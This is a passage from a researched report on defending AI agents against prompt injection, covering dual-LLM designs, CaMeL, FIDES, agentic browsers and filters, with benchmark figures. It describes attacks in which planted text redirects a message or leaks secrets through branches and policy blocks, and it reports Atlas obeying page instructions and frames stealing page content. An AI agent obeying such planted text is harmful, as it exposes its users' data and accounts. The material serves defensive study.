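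| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can distort only its own result | Tasks that don't split up by document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The planning model never reads the planted text | Plans that depend on the full content of a document |
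| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the untrusted text | Planted text can't change the program | Tasks that the model can't specify in advance |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | The user's wording can't manipulate that answer | Details of the request that the final answer needed |

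Planted text can still do damage when the assistant follows a plan made in advance. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan fixes the recipient and the tool. Planted text in a calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the message that the boss receives.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning in advance, because a stranger's email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. The plan must still be flexible enough for requests such as notifying all the user's regular collaborators, whose number and addresses the assistant doesn't know at the start. For agents that must handle any task, the researchers think reliable guarantees are unlikely with current language models.

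### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM pattern with a record of where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
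3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the result as a variable, tagged with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send Bob a message. A planted instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The plan doesn't change, but the address comes from an untrusted source, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. The policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, which makes the system less useful.

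*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL also checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a long task may fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks some rules against the whole plan before any tool runs and gives the model a chance to repair the plan.

CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that skips a branch when a bank balance is high. The branch would have changed a variable, so the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret because no code changed it. CaMeL also doesn't track the loop that restarts failed plans. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest.

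CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover every leak, because a plan can branch on answers taken from untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, notes that untrusted data can still steer the program between branches already in the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a case in which a planted answer depends on a secret, and the branch the program then takes reveals that secret to the attacker. These gaps are narrower than the one left by an open email tool, because an attacker can't freely write the plan.

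Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking is correct. With enforcement always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. A strong guarantee therefore doesn't always halve the agent's usefulness.

### FIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduced FIDES, which gives each item one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines items, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who could read every part may read it. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl another, only Ben may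 read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it. Data may go out only if

$$R \subseteq S$$

where $R$ is the set of people who will receive it and $S$ the set allowed to read it. For some tools, a developer can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

An agent that reads one untrusted email would normally lose permission to take consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading. If the planning model needs a fact from a stored result, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, a quarantined model can answer yes or no. That answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because one bit can hardly carry an instruction.

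Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES let through 21 without policy checks and none with them, after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's scoring by hand. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when no one was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
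| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies reduced the number of tasks an ordinary agent completed. FIDES recovered much of that loss, except in travel, but it still completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Others occurred because GPT-4o mishandled variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so the policies probably reduce task completion less with current models.

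FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a developer can't know in advance which types future attacks will use. FIDES also doesn't stop an agent from revealing a little through its choice of actions, since an observer may learn something from whether the agent calls a tool. A malicious email can also make the quarantined model return an empty summary, unless the policy requires every argument to be trusted. A filter can still help here by removing some of the text that would corrupt the summary.

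### When the separation of websites rests on the model

Web browsers have a deterministic defence called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. A University of Washington news article dates it to 1995. A user can have a hostile page and a bank's website both open, and the browser keeps them apart without judging whether either is malicious.

An AI agent in the browser can bypass that separation if it can read one site and type into another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They built pages that contained a frame from a different site, as pages with adverts often do, and asked each agent about the content.

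ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read the frame from the other site, but Brave's Leo, Copilot in Edge and Firefox's AI mode did not. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, and only when the user pressed a button to summarise it. That limit holds even if planted text deceives the model, but it makes the agent far less useful.

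On Atlas, the researchers demonstrated that a page could steal content from a frame inside it, and that a frame could steal content from the page around it. A hostile advert on an email site could use the second attack to steal messages.

The researchers didn't find a working injection for the other three. In a simple test, they asked each agent to follow the page's instructions, which is easier for an attacker than a real injection. Atlas complied, while the models in the other three refused. Those refusals kept the sites separate, so the user's protection depended on the model's resistance to injection. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include an end-to-end injection attack. That is a fair objection to a claim about how often such attacks succeed, but the finding about access doesn't depend on how often they succeed.

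Claude in Chrome could also run its own JavaScript code inside pages, and both it and Atlas in agent mode could read text in password fields. Several agents mixed information from different sites in their chat memory, so even without an injection, a fake bank's telephone number could later appear in an answer about the real bank.

Simply restoring the old rule for agents works poorly. *SPIDES* (2026) describes tests of a guard that asks for approval whenever an agent moves data between sites. In a harmless task that needed such a transfer, the guard asked for approval in all 25 runs. In an attack within one social network, a message contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into their public profile. The guard never asked, and the attack succeeded all 25 times. The boundary between sites often differs from the boundary between private and public data,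 which is why researchers are also trying information-flow labels in browsers.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Vendors have changed these products since the tests, so the results for each browser may be out of date.

### The dispute over filters

Red Hat argues that a small, fast filter can miss disguised instructions that the main model can interpret, while a filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. Agents have more connections to guard, between models, tools and data stores, and each added filter can itself fail unpredictably. Red Hat likens filters to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on badly secured websites but don't make the websites secure.

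False confidence in a filter is most worrying when it changes other decisions. A company that would never let strangers operate its payment system may give an email agent access to that system because the agent has a filter. The filter makes each attack less likely to succeed, but the payment access makes a successful attack more damaging, so the company may end up worse off than if it had neither.

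Filters can be useful without stopping every attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who favour restrictive designs, accept that filters make attacks harder, because an attacker has to get past both the filter and the main model. Microsoft argues for probabilistic defences where no deterministic one exists. A detector's alerts can also reveal an attack campaign even if the detector misses some of the campaign's emails.

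Filters are also easier to add to existing products than CaMeL or FIDES, which require developers to rebuild the agent, label its data and write policies. Both also leave the agent unable to complete some tasks. A chatbot that only summarises public web pages gives an attacker few ways to do harm, so a filter may be enough for it. For an agent that can move money, the critics have the better case. The filter is worth having, but the limits on payments should be strict enough to keep losses acceptable if it fails.

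### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the main software security risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks for LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it kept this position in the newest list. Practitioners' concern closely matches the evidence from real incidents for the exposure of sensitive information, another risk on the list, but less closely for prompt injection. The ranking is therefore a reason to plan for prompt injection, but it does not measure how often attacks happen.

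David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre addresses design more directly. It follows a European standard for AI security, ETSI TS 104 223, and prioritises limiting what the system can do over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. A designer should assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C also cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to tools than the stranger.

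In a later section on making attacks harder, the post recommends marking untrusted text to reduce risk, but it warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. It also advises operators to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may expose one before it succeeds. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.
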